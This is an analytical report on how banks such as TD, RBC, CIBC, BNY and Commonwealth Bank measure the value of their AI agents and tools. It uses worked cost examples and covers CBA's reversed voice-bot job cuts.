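It could also come from the way TD counts. PYMNTS's *TD Bank Scales AI to Fix AML Program* describes both halves of the C$1 billion target as "annualized". Suppose TD launched a tool on 1 October that saves C$1 million a month. By the end of the fiscal year it would have saved C$1 million, but its annualised saving would be C$12 million. If TD counts its yearly results the same way as its target, it had not yet realised some of the C$334 million when the year ended.

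### C$1 billion, not C$500 million

Chouiekh gives a different history of the target, based on information from Evident. In that version, TD first aimed for C$200 million of "annualized revenue productivity" and C$100 million of savings, and later raised the combined target to C$500 million.

TD's own transcript contradicts this. Chun gave the target as C$1 billion at the investor day. Nine days later, *Canada’s banks are starting to cash in on AI investments* (Brownell, 2025) reported the same total, made up of C$500 million of revenue and C$500 million of savings. Chun repeated the C$1 billion figure on TD's first earnings call of 2026, according to Banking Dive. Evident may have mistaken one half of the target for the whole.

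TD's progress is harder to judge. Banking Dive reports that AI brought TD C$170 million in 2025. PYMNTS's *TD Bank Group Implemented 75 AI Use Cases in 2025* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Chun said TD expected its AI use cases to bring C$200 million of "incremental value" in 2026. If "incremental" means on top of the previous year's gains, the C$334 million brings the yearly total to about C$504 million, and TD is halfway to its target. If C$334 million is the whole amount, TD is a third of the way there.

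I would lean towards the first reading on the word alone, but TD's results for the year are the more cautious basis for a forecast.

In December 2026, TD raised a different target, for cost cuts. AlphaSense's *The Toronto-Dominion Bank Earnings*, a summary of the bank's fourth-quarter call, reports that TD now aims for C$4 billion in cuts by fiscal 2029, up from a range of C$2 billion to C$2.5 billion. Catenaa reports that TD expected more than C$500 million of the original cuts to come from AI. Adding the cost cuts to the C$1 billion of AI value would therefore count about C$500 million twice.

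TD's cost programme also combines AI with other improvements. Chun told investors that the bank would use "AI and automation" to simplify its 20 biggest processes and save half a billion dollars. Some of that saving may come from cutting unnecessary steps, as in the fee-complaint example, where removing old rules saved far more than the agent did.

### How much comes from agents?

On the August call, Chun said TD expected further value from predictive, generative and agentic AI. Predictive AI estimates things like the chance that a borrower will repay, and generative AI produces text or other content. Chun did not give a separate amount for agents in his prepared remarks.

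The timing suggests that agents contributed little. TD had already counted C$145 million, over 40% of the year's total, by the end of April, but Crosman did not describe its first agent until late May. The agent may have been in use somewhat earlier, but it can hardly account for much of the first half's gains, or any of the C$170 million from 2025.

TD also has many other AI tools that could account for the money. More than 20,000 client-facing employees have a generative AI tool that finds answers. At the investor day, Chun forecast that AI claims management would save TD's insurance business C$40 million. TD's finance chief said in August that the insurance business had saved over C$100 million on claims in nine months, but he didn't say how much of that was due to AI. TD's AI value for the same nine months was C$195 million, so the total could change a lot depending on how much of the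 insurance savings TD credits to AI.

### The mortgage agent

TD's first agent prepares mortgage applications for a decision. It reads the borrower's documents, gathers any that are missing and checks the data. According to Catenaa, it then delivers a "pre-adjudication decision" in under three minutes.

In lending, adjudication means deciding whether to approve a loan, so a pre-adjudication decision should be preliminary. Presumably an underwriter or TD's usual lending rules then determine whether the loan is approved. Catenaa adds that the agent adapts to complicated borrowers without additional human oversight, but that may apply only to preparing the application. Letting an agent approve mortgages alone would be much riskier for a bank than letting it request a missing pay slip.

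Crosman reports that the agent takes 15 hours off a mortgage decision, and PYMNTS's *TD Bank Says AI Is Cutting Mortgage Approvals* reports a drop from 15 hours to 3 minutes. As with BMO's Aura, the hours could be work or waiting. Catenaa calls them "manual review", but 15 hours is about two working days, which seems like a lot for collecting documents and checking data on one application. It seems more likely that an application spent much of that time in a queue.

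Suppose TD receives 10,000 applications and an hour of staff time costs $40. If the agent replaces 15 hours of work on each application, it saves $6 million, provided the bank stops paying for the hours. If it replaces one hour of work and 14 hours of waiting, it saves $400,000. Only the $6 million saving would meet BMO's minimum for a project that reduces costs.

Shorter waits can also bring in revenue. Chun credited "speed and specialization" when TD's Canadian home lending grew by 4% over the year to July. But at the investor day in 2025, before TD had the agent, Chun said the bank was already approving mortgages in hours instead of days. Growth then slowed to 3% in the fourth quarter, according to AlphaSense. That isn't evidence against the agent either, because interest rates and house sales affect mortgage lending far more than a faster document check does. TD would need a comparison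 group to measure the agent's effect on lending.

On 13 October 2026, TD announced that it was expanding its use of agents across its mortgage operations. Chun had named consumer lending, from application to funding, in August as one of the first areas where TD would concentrate its AI work, along with software development and contact centres. Banking Dive quotes him as wanting to "build once and use many times".

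Reuse makes each new agent cheaper, but it also makes a bad one harder to identify and remove. Suppose TD builds one component that reads pay slips and uses it in its mortgage, car loan and credit card agents. If the component misreads overtime pay, all three agents make the same mistake. TD also has to decide how to divide any savings from the component among them. If it switches off the mortgage agent, it still has to run the component for the other two, so it saves less than the mortgage agent's share of the costs.

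### What RBC means by "enterprise value"

At its investor day in March 2025, RBC said it expected AI to generate C$700 million to C$1 billion in "enterprise value" by 2027. The term normally means the price of buying a whole company, calculated as the market value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Investors rarely use the measure for banks, because a bank's deposits are technically debt.

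RBC probably means something simpler, namely the yearly benefit of AI to the whole enterprise, from higher revenue and lower costs. Brownell treats the target as an expected return on investment and reports it beside TD's yearly one. But the wording would also fit a total built up over several years, or an increase in what RBC is worth to its shareholders. The difference is enormous:

| If C$700 million to C$1 billion is... | AI has to bring in |
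|---|---|
| a yearly benefit | C$700 million to C$1 billion a year |
| a total over three years | C$233 million to C$333 million a year on average |
| an increase in market value, at 15 times yearly profit | C$47 million to C$67 million a year after tax |

The multiple of 15 is an assumption, but any realistic multiple would give a similar result. Under the least demanding interpretation, RBC could reach the top of its range with about a fifteenth of the yearly gain it would need under the most demanding.

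Brownell quotes an Evident report as saying that a forecast like this "reflects genuine operational maturity rather than optics". That seems too generous, because a bank can publish a forecast without having measured anything. RBC will only be able to show that it met this one if it also explains what it counted. By October 2026, it had published a target but no realised amount.

If RBC's profit rises again in 2027, analysts won't be able to tell from its accounts how much of the increase came from AI. Royal Bank of Canada (2026) reported a profit of C$23.1 billion for fiscal 2026, up C$2.7 billion from the year before. If the AI target is a yearly benefit before tax, and RBC pays a quarter of it in tax, meeting the target would add between C$525 million and C$750 million to profit, or about 2% to 3% of the 2026 total. The 2026 increase was more than three times the higher amount, and RBC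 attributed it partly to growth in wealth management.

### CIBC's hours and the $25 assistant

CIBC's AI tools reportedly saved its staff 1.2 million hours in one quarter, equal to the full-time work of about 2,700 people. That is about 24 hours for each of the bank's roughly 50,000 employees, or 8 hours a month. At $40 an hour, the time would be worth $48 million a quarter.

CIBC gains that money only if it stops paying for the saved hours or uses them to bring in revenue. Most employees who save 8 hours a month still receive the same salary.

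CIBC has also said that its AI platform helped generate more than $1 billion in new deposits. The bank earns only the difference between what it pays for deposits and what it makes by lending or investing them. At a hypothetical difference of 2%, $1 billion in deposits would bring in $20 million a year. Less of that would be due to the platform if some of the customers would have brought their money to CIBC anyway.

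CIBC's AI is getting more expensive. Its in-house assistant, CAI, cost about $3 per user per month. A new version, CAI 2.0, cost more when 300 employees tested it, and CIBC's goal is $25. The new version may have cost more because newer AI tools often work through a task in many steps, and each step uses computing power.

At $25 per user per month, 300 users cost $7,500 a month, which is negligible for a bank. But 50,000 users cost $15 million a year, compared with $1.8 million at the old price.

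Still, the assistant seems to need very little success to pay for itself. For an employee who costs $40 an hour:

*Break-even time = $25 ÷ $40 × 60 minutes = 37.5 minutes a month*

That is less than two minutes per working day. For an employee who costs $80 an hour, the break-even time is only about 19 minutes a month. One good summary of a long document could save that much. CIBC's staff reportedly save 8 hours a month, almost 13 times the break-even time at $40 an hour.

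The break-even point is low because software is cheap compared with people, but the calculation assumes that every minute saved is worth its share of a salary. If all 50,000 employees saved 37.5 minutes a month, they would save 31,250 hours, the work of about 200 full-time employees. CIBC could not cut 200 jobs, because the time would be scattered across the bank in pieces of under two minutes a day. It would have spent $1.25 million that month with no resulting saving in its accounts.

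A large time saving is much easier to turn into money when it is concentrated in one team. If an assistant saves each person on a team of 20 8 hours a month, the team gains about one full-time employee's hours. When somebody leaves, the manager may not need to hire a replacement.

The break-even time also leaves out the cost of mistakes. In the fee-complaint example, each error cost $300 to correct. One extra $300 error per user per year would cost as much as a year of CAI 2.0 at $25 a month, so each employee would have to save twice as much time to break even.

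CIBC should also compare the new version with the old one. If CAI already saves an employee 8 hours a month for $3, those hours don't justify paying $25. The new version would have to save at least 33 more minutes a month, valued at $40 an hour, to cover the extra $22. The 300 testers could help CIBC find out whether it does, if the bank picked them at random and compared them with colleagues who kept the old version. If they were volunteers who love AI, their results would probably overstate the benefit.

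A better break-even calculation would include only the saved time that CIBC turns into lower costs or higher profit. If its AI tools kept saving 1.2 million hours a quarter, the time would be worth $192 million a year at $40 an hour. To cover a $15 million bill, CIBC would have to turn about one in 13 of those hours into lower costs or higher profit. It may well be able to do that, but showing it would take evidence from budgets and staffing rather than an estimate of minutes saved.

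### Choosing an agent to switch off

A bank cannot use any of these three measures to determine which agent to switch off. TD's and RBC's amounts cover all their AI, and CIBC's hours cover its whole staff, so a few excellent tools can make the totals high even if many others are useless.

TD expected C$200 million in 2026 from the 75 use cases it had implemented the year before, an average of about C$2.7 million each. That is less than BMO's minimum for a cost-cutting project, even if BMO's amount is in Canadian dollars. But individual tools could be far above or below the average. If five of the use cases brought in C$190 million in total, TD would hit its target with the other 70 averaging about C$143,000 each, and many of those 70 could cost more to run than they bring in.

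A total that leaves out costs can discourage a bank from switching off an agent that loses money. The fee-complaint agent replaced $480,000 of clerks' time a year but lost $50,000 overall. If the bank counted only the time replaced, switching the agent off would raise profit by $50,000 but reduce reported AI value by $480,000, so an executive whose bonus depended on AI value would want to keep it.

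CIBC's cost per user is more useful for small decisions. If the bank's costs depend on the number of users, it could identify employees who hardly ever open the assistant and stop paying for their access, without having to decide what a minute of their time is worth. But heavy use doesn't prove that the assistant is valuable, because an employee might spend an hour a day correcting bad drafts.

TD must have added up estimates for individual tools or groups of tools to arrive at C$334 million, so it probably has a list that would be far more informative than the total. If TD also subtracted each tool's costs, including review and errors, it could start its search for tools to switch off with those that have the lowest net value.

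## BNY: agents with human managers and performance reviews

BNY, a New York bank that mainly serves other financial institutions, assigns a human manager to each of its more complex agents. In principle, the bank can ask that manager whether the agent is worth keeping, which it couldn't learn from a yearly total like TD's.

BNY calls these agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) says each can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, so it can use the bank's systems much as a person would. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026, adds that each has an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. According to Mousavizadeh and Ayles, BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, said in November 2025 that every digital employee had a human manager.

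One digital employee corrects payment instructions. Another finds flaws in software, writes a patch and submits it to a manager for approval (HR Grapevine, 2025). Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered digital employees their own emails* reports that each copy of an agent works in one small team, to limit how much information it sees.

BNY had nearly 140 digital employees in May 2026, by Microsoft's count. It isn't clear how many different agents that is. *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (Fast Company, July 2025) described only two "personas", one for coding and one for validating payment instructions, each working in several teams. Three months later, BNY reported more than 100 digital employees. The bank has a 16-step approval process for new agents, so it seems unlikely to have designed about 100 in that time. It may count each copy separately, in which case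 a persona that works in 20 teams is 20 digital employees. BNY could then switch one off while identical copies kept running in other teams.

### The 2 a.m. query

Microsoft gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails BNY at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled. A digital employee reads the message, judges how urgent it is and pulls records from several systems. It then drafts a reply in a suitable tone and queues it for a human manager to review before it goes out.

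The agent can work at any hour, but the client still has to wait for the manager to review the reply. When it is 2 a.m. in New York, it is early or mid-afternoon in Hong Kong. If the manager works in New York and starts at 8 a.m., the reply arrives in the evening, when the client has probably gone home. BNY could reply much sooner by using reviewers in Singapore or Pune, where it also has offices. Microsoft reports that queries that once waited days are now resolved the same day, which would be true whether the reviewers were in New York or Asia.

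The manager also has to check more than the draft itself. Suppose the agent blames a payment's delay on a missing country code, but a colleague added the code hours ago and the transfer is really waiting for another bank. The reply would sound plausible but be wrong. The manager would have to open the records to notice, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

### Nearly 80% fewer open investigations

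BNY's payments team used to fix problems like missing country codes and garbled addresses by hand in thousands of payments a day. It tried ordinary automation, but Rachel Lewis, who leads AI adoption in BNY's operations, told Microsoft that maintaining the bots left people "effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

In spring 2025, her team and BNY's engineers built a digital employee with one narrow task. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out whether, say, "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person.

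Microsoft reports that validating a payment now takes less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. It doesn't give the period, the starting number or a comparison group for the drop in investigations. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the 80% figure in October but cites the Microsoft case study, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

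The number of open investigations is a backlog, which depends on two things:

*Open investigations = new investigations per day × average days each one stays open*

The published figure could mean either that BNY closes investigations faster or that fewer payments go wrong. Suppose 100 investigations begin every day and each stays open for five days, so the backlog is 500. If BNY starts closing them in one day, the backlog falls to 100, a drop of 80%, even though just as many payments go wrong. Clients would be happier, but the staff might do the same amount of work on each case. If 80% fewer payments went wrong, the backlog would also fall by 80%, and BNY would save most of that work.

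Other changes may have contributed to the fall in investigations. BNY finished a reorganisation in the second quarter of 2026 that brought its product, technology and operations teams closer together. Payments staff also started comparing clients on the quality of their data, which may have persuaded some clients to send better addresses. But BNY's international payments business was growing, according to Benzinga's *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and more payments should mean more investigations. The agents probably caused some of such a large fall, though nobody outside the bank can estimate how much.

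BNY was in a good position to use a comparison group, because it deploys copies of an agent team by team.

Microsoft is also a supplier to BNY. About half of the bank's workforce has licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the bank's own AI platform, Eliza, runs partly on Microsoft's cloud. Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) notes that BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, sits on the board of OpenAI. Neither company had much reason to publish a disappointing number, though that doesn't make the 80% figure false.

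### From minutes to money

The time saving is easier to interpret, but it may leave out the human review. Suppose BNY corrects 3,000 payments a day (an invented number), each of which used to take a clerk five and a half minutes. If the 30 seconds covers only the agent's time and a clerk then spends two minutes checking the correction, BNY saves three and a half minutes of staff time per payment. That comes to 175 hours a day, or the work of about 22 people.

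BNY prefers to call such gains "capacity", meaning time it can spend on other work. On the July earnings call, the analyst Mike Mayo asked what AI had contributed financially. Vince answered that BNY was getting a return, but said "we don't break out the very specific economic numbers". The finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, said the bank's spending on AI was quite modest within an engineering budget of about $4 billion.

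BNY does publish its revenue per employee, which rose from $338,000 in 2022 to $401,000 in 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *BNY skipped the ‘tokenmaxxing’ craze. Here’s what AI metrics it tracks instead*). This is a poor measure of what AI contributes, because BNY's revenue depends heavily on markets. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 13% higher than a year earlier, and roughly a third of the increase was net interest income, which rose mainly because BNY reinvested its securities at higher yields.

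The number of employees also fell by 7% over the same year. McDonogh said on the call that this was "a result of everything" rather than a target. Two weeks later, Estrada quoted him as saying, "We haven't reduced the footprint", which is hard to reconcile with the 7% drop unless by "footprint" he meant something other than staff.

### What goes into the review

Vince has said that human managers give the agents performance reviews, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*. Microsoft describes a live dashboard that tracks how much work an agent has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed, and whether reviewers approved its output. Microsoft doesn't say how often managers formally review the agents.

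Andy Winskill, a consultant who spoke to American Banker, recommends sampling an agent's output almost every day, because its accuracy can drift. Daily checks are quite effective when an agent handles a high volume of work. Suppose an agent drafts 2,000 replies a day and reviewers normally send back 5% of them, or 100. If they sent back 140 one day, the manager could be fairly sure something had changed, because chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 20. A clerk who writes 40 replies a day would need 50 working days to produce as much evidence.

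Daily checks are much less useful for catching rare mistakes. At the same volume, an error that happens once in 100,000 cases would turn up about once every 50 working days. One badly misrouted payment could cost more than the agent saves in a year.

The approval rate can also mislead. Microsoft says reviewers sent back some of the payments agent's responses because of old habits, even though the responses weren't wrong. The team dealt with this through "coaching, recalibration, retraining", but it isn't clear whether that meant changing the reviewers or the agent. If BNY trained the agent to follow the reviewers' habits, its approval rate would have risen without its answers improving.

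Reviewers can also be too lenient. Someone who has approved 50 good drafts in a row may only skim the next one, so carelessness raises the approval rate too. BNY could check for this by occasionally adding drafts with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

None of the four measures is financial, so they can't show whether an agent pays for itself. BMO's report card has the same limitation, but BMO asks for a minimum return before it builds anything.

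### After a bad review

When Finextra reported that the agents would get their own email accounts, a reader joked in the comments that they could now be sacked for poor performance. There seems to be no public record of BNY doing this. Microsoft doesn't name any digital employee that BNY has retired, and it describes only coaching and retraining as responses to poor reviews.

BNY may have retired some AI agents without announcing it. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the number of agents in production rose from 70 to more than 130 in less than a year. That increase doesn't show whether any were retired, because BNY could have reached 130 by adding 60, or by adding 80 and retiring 20.

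BNY's head of talent, Michelle O'Reilly, is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a sort of HR department for agents. It will handle onboarding, scorecards and eventually "offboarding" when a better version comes along. That would replace an agent rather than switch it off. An agent that isn't worth running may never have a better version, so BNY would need some other reason to review whether the job needs an agent at all.

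The agency could provide one. O'Reilly wants it to help managers decide whether a new task needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. BNY could ask that question again a year after launch, when it would have results to base the answer on.

It may be better for the agency to ask than for the agent's own manager, because a manager who has lost several clerks since the agent arrived would have to get them back before switching it off.

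BNY also has little reason to retire agents just to save on computing. McDonogh told Estrada that the cost of tokens, the units of text suppliers use to price language models, was "modest within modest" relative to the engineering budget. If so, reviewers' time probably costs more than tokens for many agents, and it won't appear on the software bill.

### How much like an employee?

Comparing agents to employees helps BNY decide who is responsible. If a digital employee sends a payment to the wrong country, BNY knows whose job it was to catch the mistake. A separate login lets BNY limit or revoke an agent's access with the controls it already has for staff, and should make the agent's actions easier to trace if supervisors ask for records.

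A named manager is less useful if they have no time to check an agent's work or can't fix the problems they find. Lewis oversees several agents alongside thousands of human staff, so she presumably relies on others to check individual payments. Sumeet Chabria, the former Bank of America executive, recommends in American Banker that the people who built an agent share responsibility for managing it, since they know how to fix it.

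The comparison is more misleading when there are many copies of an agent. If 20 clerks in 20 teams each correct 100 addresses a day and one wrongly believes that "York" is always in England, the other 19 teams are unaffected. If BNY replaces the clerks with 20 copies of an agent that makes this mistake, all 20 teams have the problem. Each manager might see two bad corrections a day and conclude that the agent is 98% accurate, which sounds good for a new hire. Across the bank, 40 payments a day would have the same fault, and nobody would see the pattern without combining the reviews.

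BNY would then have to suspend all 20 copies, not just the one whose manager complained. All 20 teams would suddenly need people who still knew how to do the work. This would be much less likely with 20 clerks, who would hardly ever all be absent on the same day.

A good record is also a less reliable guide to future work for an agent than for a person. A clerk who has been careful for five years will probably be careful next month. But if a supplier updates the language model behind an agent, every agent using that model can change at once, and their past reviews will be of software that BNY no longer runs. Eliza can use models from different suppliers, which gives BNY some protection if it can keep the old model running while it tests the new one.

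BNY could give the updated agent 5,000 old payments with known answers, compare its mistakes with the previous version's, and try it in one team before changing the other 19. No manager could test an employee this way. Because the teams share one agent, a mistake spreads to all of them, but it is also quicker to fix, since BNY would correct the agent once instead of retraining 20 clerks one by one.

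## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a voice bot and 45 reversed job cuts

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest lender, announced 45 redundancies and said a voice bot had reduced calls to its staff. A trade union challenged the claim about calls. Less than four weeks after announcing the redundancies, CBA withdrew them and apologised. Outsiders could not check BNY's similar claim of an 80% fall in open investigations.

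The bot answers customers' calls to the bank. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports that it identifies callers, verifies them and checks balances. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, it also works out what each caller wants and passes them to a specialist when necessary. CBA doesn't seem to have said whether the bot uses a language model, so it may not be an AI agent in the strict sense. But a bank would face the same problem in measuring how many calls an agent saves.

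### June to August 2025

The bot went live in June, according to the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff. On 28 July, the union told members in *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs* that CBA would replace 45 roles with the bot and cut 90 in all. The bank confirmed the 45 job cuts the next day and denied moving jobs offshore, Lahiri (2025) reported in *Australian lender CBA to cut 45 jobs in AI shift*.

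CBA told the union the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week. Staff said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says CBA repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, in August. The volumes mattered because a job is genuinely redundant under Australian law only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it.

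CBA reversed the job cuts on 21 August, four days before another hearing was due. Marin-Guzman and Eyers (2025) report in *Commonwealth Bank Reverses AI Job Cuts, Calls Back Human Workers* that the bank conceded at the Commission that it still needed people for its growing workload. A spokesperson told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

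The bank didn't say in its statement what it had failed to consider. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. If that is accurate, CBA may have known that calls were rising when it announced the cuts, and assumed the rise would soon end.

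It had little time to find out. The bot had been running for eight weeks at most.

### How much work is 2,000 calls?

CBA's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). The bot's reduction of 2,000 calls a week would be about 0.6% of the 350,000 calls in a seven-day week, or 0.8% of the 250,000 in a five-day week. The centre may have been somewhat less busy in 2025, but the reduction was still tiny. An app outage or a change in interest rates could easily change the weekly number of calls by more than that.

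The claimed reduction also looks too small to justify 45 redundancies. Information Age puts the number of contact centre staff at 2,400, which gives a rough estimate of how many people 2,000 calls keep busy:

*350,000 calls ÷ 2,400 staff ≈ 146 calls per person per week*

*2,000 calls ÷ 146 ≈ 14 people*

Assuming the 3,000 staff that MPA reports and a five-day week, the 2,000 calls are the work of 24 people. Balance checks are probably shorter than the average call, so even the lower estimate of 14 may be too high. CBA announced two to three times as many redundancies as the 2,000 calls would support, even if all of those calls really disappeared.

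CBA may have expected other savings. If the bot verifies callers before a person picks up, it shortens the calls that staff take. Saving 15 seconds on each of 350,000 calls would free about 1,460 hours a week, the work of roughly 38 full-time employees. That would save far more staff time than the 2,000 calls, but it wouldn't show up in a count of calls. CBA's claim to the union, however, was about the number of calls, and staff could dispute that.

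### Fewer calls and more calls

The bank and its staff could both have been right. In a hypothetical call centre, 1,000 workers answer 100,000 calls a week in May, or 100 each. In June the bank introduces a bot that handles 2,000 calls a week without a worker's help. The table shows July under three assumptions about how often customers call.

| Invented call centre in July | Customers ring 5% less | No change | Customers ring 5% more |
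|---|---|---|---|
| Calls from customers | 95,000 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| Calls the bot completes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Calls staff answer | 93,000 | 98,000 | 103,000 |
| Change in staff calls since May | −7,000 | −2,000 | +3,000 |
| Workers needed | 930 | 980 | 1,030 |

In each case, the bot saves staff 2,000 calls, and the bank would need 20 more workers without it. But a manager who compared July with May would conclude that the bot had saved 7,000 calls if customers rang less, or created 3,000 if they rang more.

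CBA's situation in 2025 seems to have resembled the last column. A bank in that position could truthfully say that its bot had taken 2,000 calls off its staff, even if the staff were right that they were answering more calls than before. If the bank then dismissed 20 people because the bot was doing their work, it would have 980 workers for a job that needed 1,030, and would have to ask them to work overtime.

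A bank that switches off tools with no measurable result could make the opposite mistake. In the last column's scenario, it would see calls rise after the launch, decide the bot had failed and turn it off, which would send another 2,000 calls a week to already overworked staff. If customers rang 5% less, a bot that completed no calls would appear to have reduced calls by 5,000, and the bank would keep it. To separate the bot's effect from the change in demand, the bank needs a comparison group, such as a random tenth of callers who go straight to a person.

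CBA doesn't seem to have published how it calculated the 2,000 figure. If calls to staff were already rising, a comparison with the months before June would have shown an increase, so the bank more likely counted the calls that ended with the bot. That method allows for changes in demand, but it assumes that a person would otherwise have taken every call the bot finished. A customer might hear her balance, hang up, notice that a payment is missing and ring again to speak to someone. Her first call would be counted as saved, although a person still had to deal with her. If a quarter of the 2,000 callers did this, the real saving would be 1,500.

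The evidence from the staff wasn't perfect either. Overtime means that a call centre has too few people for its work, which can happen even if calls haven't increased. CBA had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail bank in July, according to iTnews, and some may have been in the call centre. The bot was also taking some of the easiest calls, which would leave staff with longer ones. The union had an interest in showing that the bank still needed its members.

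CBA eventually conceded that call volumes had risen, but still insisted that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review. These claims could both be true if the bank was comparing the total with what it would have been without the bot.

### What happened to the bot

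CBA reversed the redundancies, but it seems to have left the bot running. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), published on the day of the reversal, described the bot as still handling inbound calls. The episode was therefore a failed attempt to save money by using the bot to cut jobs, not a case of a bank switching off a tool in production.

Keeping the bot may well have been sensible. Suppose each of the 2,000 weekly calls would have taken a clerk six minutes, at A$50 an hour (both figures invented). The bot would replace about A$520,000 of clerks' time a year, before its running costs. With calls rising, CBA could have saved some of that in overtime without dismissing anyone. At the same hourly cost, 45 full-time employees cost about A$4.4 million a year. CBA's mistake was to expect savings on that scale from a bot that could deliver, at best, something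 like A$520,000.

Callers to CBA were still dealing with AI in April 2026, when the bank said it tells them when they are and lets them choose another channel (CommBank, 2026). It also said that call centre waiting times had fallen by up to 40%, and credited AI tools. This is another before-and-after comparison. Waiting times depend on how many people call and how many staff answer, and CBA had meanwhile kept staff it had planned to cut.

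By July 2026 the bank had replaced a mix of older systems with a customer service platform built with Microsoft. Microsoft says the platform handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and messaging. Its central agent works out what a customer wants and sends the request to another AI tool or to a person, a job much like the voice bot's. The platform may have replaced the bot, or the two may run side by side. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* quotes Microsoft's case study as listing voice bots among the platform's "future extensions", which suggests that the 2025 bot was a separate system.

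CBA reports that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations were resolved entirely within the messaging channel. The figure excludes phone calls, which at 50,000 a day would make up about three quarters of the two million conversations. It could also overstate the agent's success in the same way as the bot's log, because a customer who gives up on a chat and phones the next day may look like one whose problem the agent solved.

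### More job cuts

CBA kept cutting jobs. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports a round of about 120 cuts, following an earlier round of about 300. The 120 included 43 jobs at Bankwest, a subsidiary in Western Australia, where automation directly affected six positions. In July, the bank announced another 176 cuts and again denied that the work was going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that more technology staff lost their jobs in September, in redundancies the union called "savage".

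By November, the bank was on course to cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). That is between 2% and 3% of the roughly 37,000 full-time positions it had in Australia in mid-2025. It isn't clear how many of these cuts are related to AI. The union blames offshoring as well as AI, and a bank may also cut jobs simply to lower costs.

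The voice bot was reportedly the first case in which CBA openly cut jobs because of AI. The bank now speaks more generally, saying in *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025) that over time some roles will change or "no longer be required" and new ones will emerge. This is probably true, but nobody can test it the way the union tested the figure of 2,000 calls a week. After its experience in 2025, CBA has a good reason to avoid linking a specific number of job cuts to a specific tool, even where the link is real.

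According to the same document, CBA checks after launch that each AI system still performs as expected and is suitable for its intended use. It also requires a root-cause analysis when an AI system is involved in an operational or compliance incident. These procedures might not have caught the problem with the voice bot, because the bank's error was in forecasting how many people it would need, and the bot itself may have worked as its designers intended.

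### Who checks when no jobs are at stake?

The union's members could see the call queue that the bank's claim was about. Some also knew the technology. In McGrath-Cohen and Marin-Guzman's *Commonwealth Bank Redundancies* (2025), affected workers say they had been training the chatbots that the bank later said would replace them. The planned cuts gave members a strong reason to speak up, and their union had a legal right to take the bank to a tribunal, where it had to defend its decision.

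If CBA had kept all 45 people and just announced that its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, the union would have had little reason to object. The bank could have multiplied those calls by a cost per call and added the result to a yearly total like TD's AI value. Customers might have noticed longer waits, but they couldn't have known whether the bot was the cause.

CBA is also testing an AI "companion" that would, for example, help a customer save for a home. Michael West Media's *Aussie bank quietly testing customer AI 'companion'* quotes Angus Sullivan, the head of CBA's retail bank, as expecting intense competition in such tools. If CBA later says the companion has made customers more loyal, call centre workers will not be able to contradict it. The customers who choose to use it may already have been more loyal, as at BBVA.

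Australian politicians, too, have mainly responded to job losses. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee called in the heads of the country's four biggest banks for two days of hearings. Its chair, Ed Husic, had said he would be interested to see whether directors' insurance covers boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences.

For most tools, a manager inside the bank whose budget depends on the saving is best placed to notice that it is false. If CBA had cut 45 salaries from the call centre's budget and left its manager to pay for the overtime, that manager would have known within weeks that something was wrong.

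## Wells Fargo and DBS: agents whose results take years to show

Staff at Commonwealth Bank could dispute the bank's claim about the voice bot within weeks because they could see the call queue. A mortgage lender may have to wait years to find out whether an agent made good decisions. Faraz Shafiq, who runs AI products at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, told a conference in August 2026 that a borrower who should never have had a loan may not default for five years. If banks switched off every agent without a measurable result after a year, they would lose their lending agents before they could tell how good they were.

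This is a good argument for patience, but it applies to fewer agents than it seems to.

### Checking a mortgage in 1,100 steps

Evident reports that Wells Fargo's mortgage process has roughly 1,100 steps. Before agents can take it over, the bank has to break each step into basic tasks whose results are, in Shafiq's words, "easy to verify."

Evident doesn't list the steps, but one likely step is an agent copying a borrower's monthly income from her pay slip. A second program could read the same slip and compare the two numbers. Another agent might calculate what share of her income goes on debt, and ordinary software could redo the calculation. These checks take seconds, and the bank can finish them before it lends any money.

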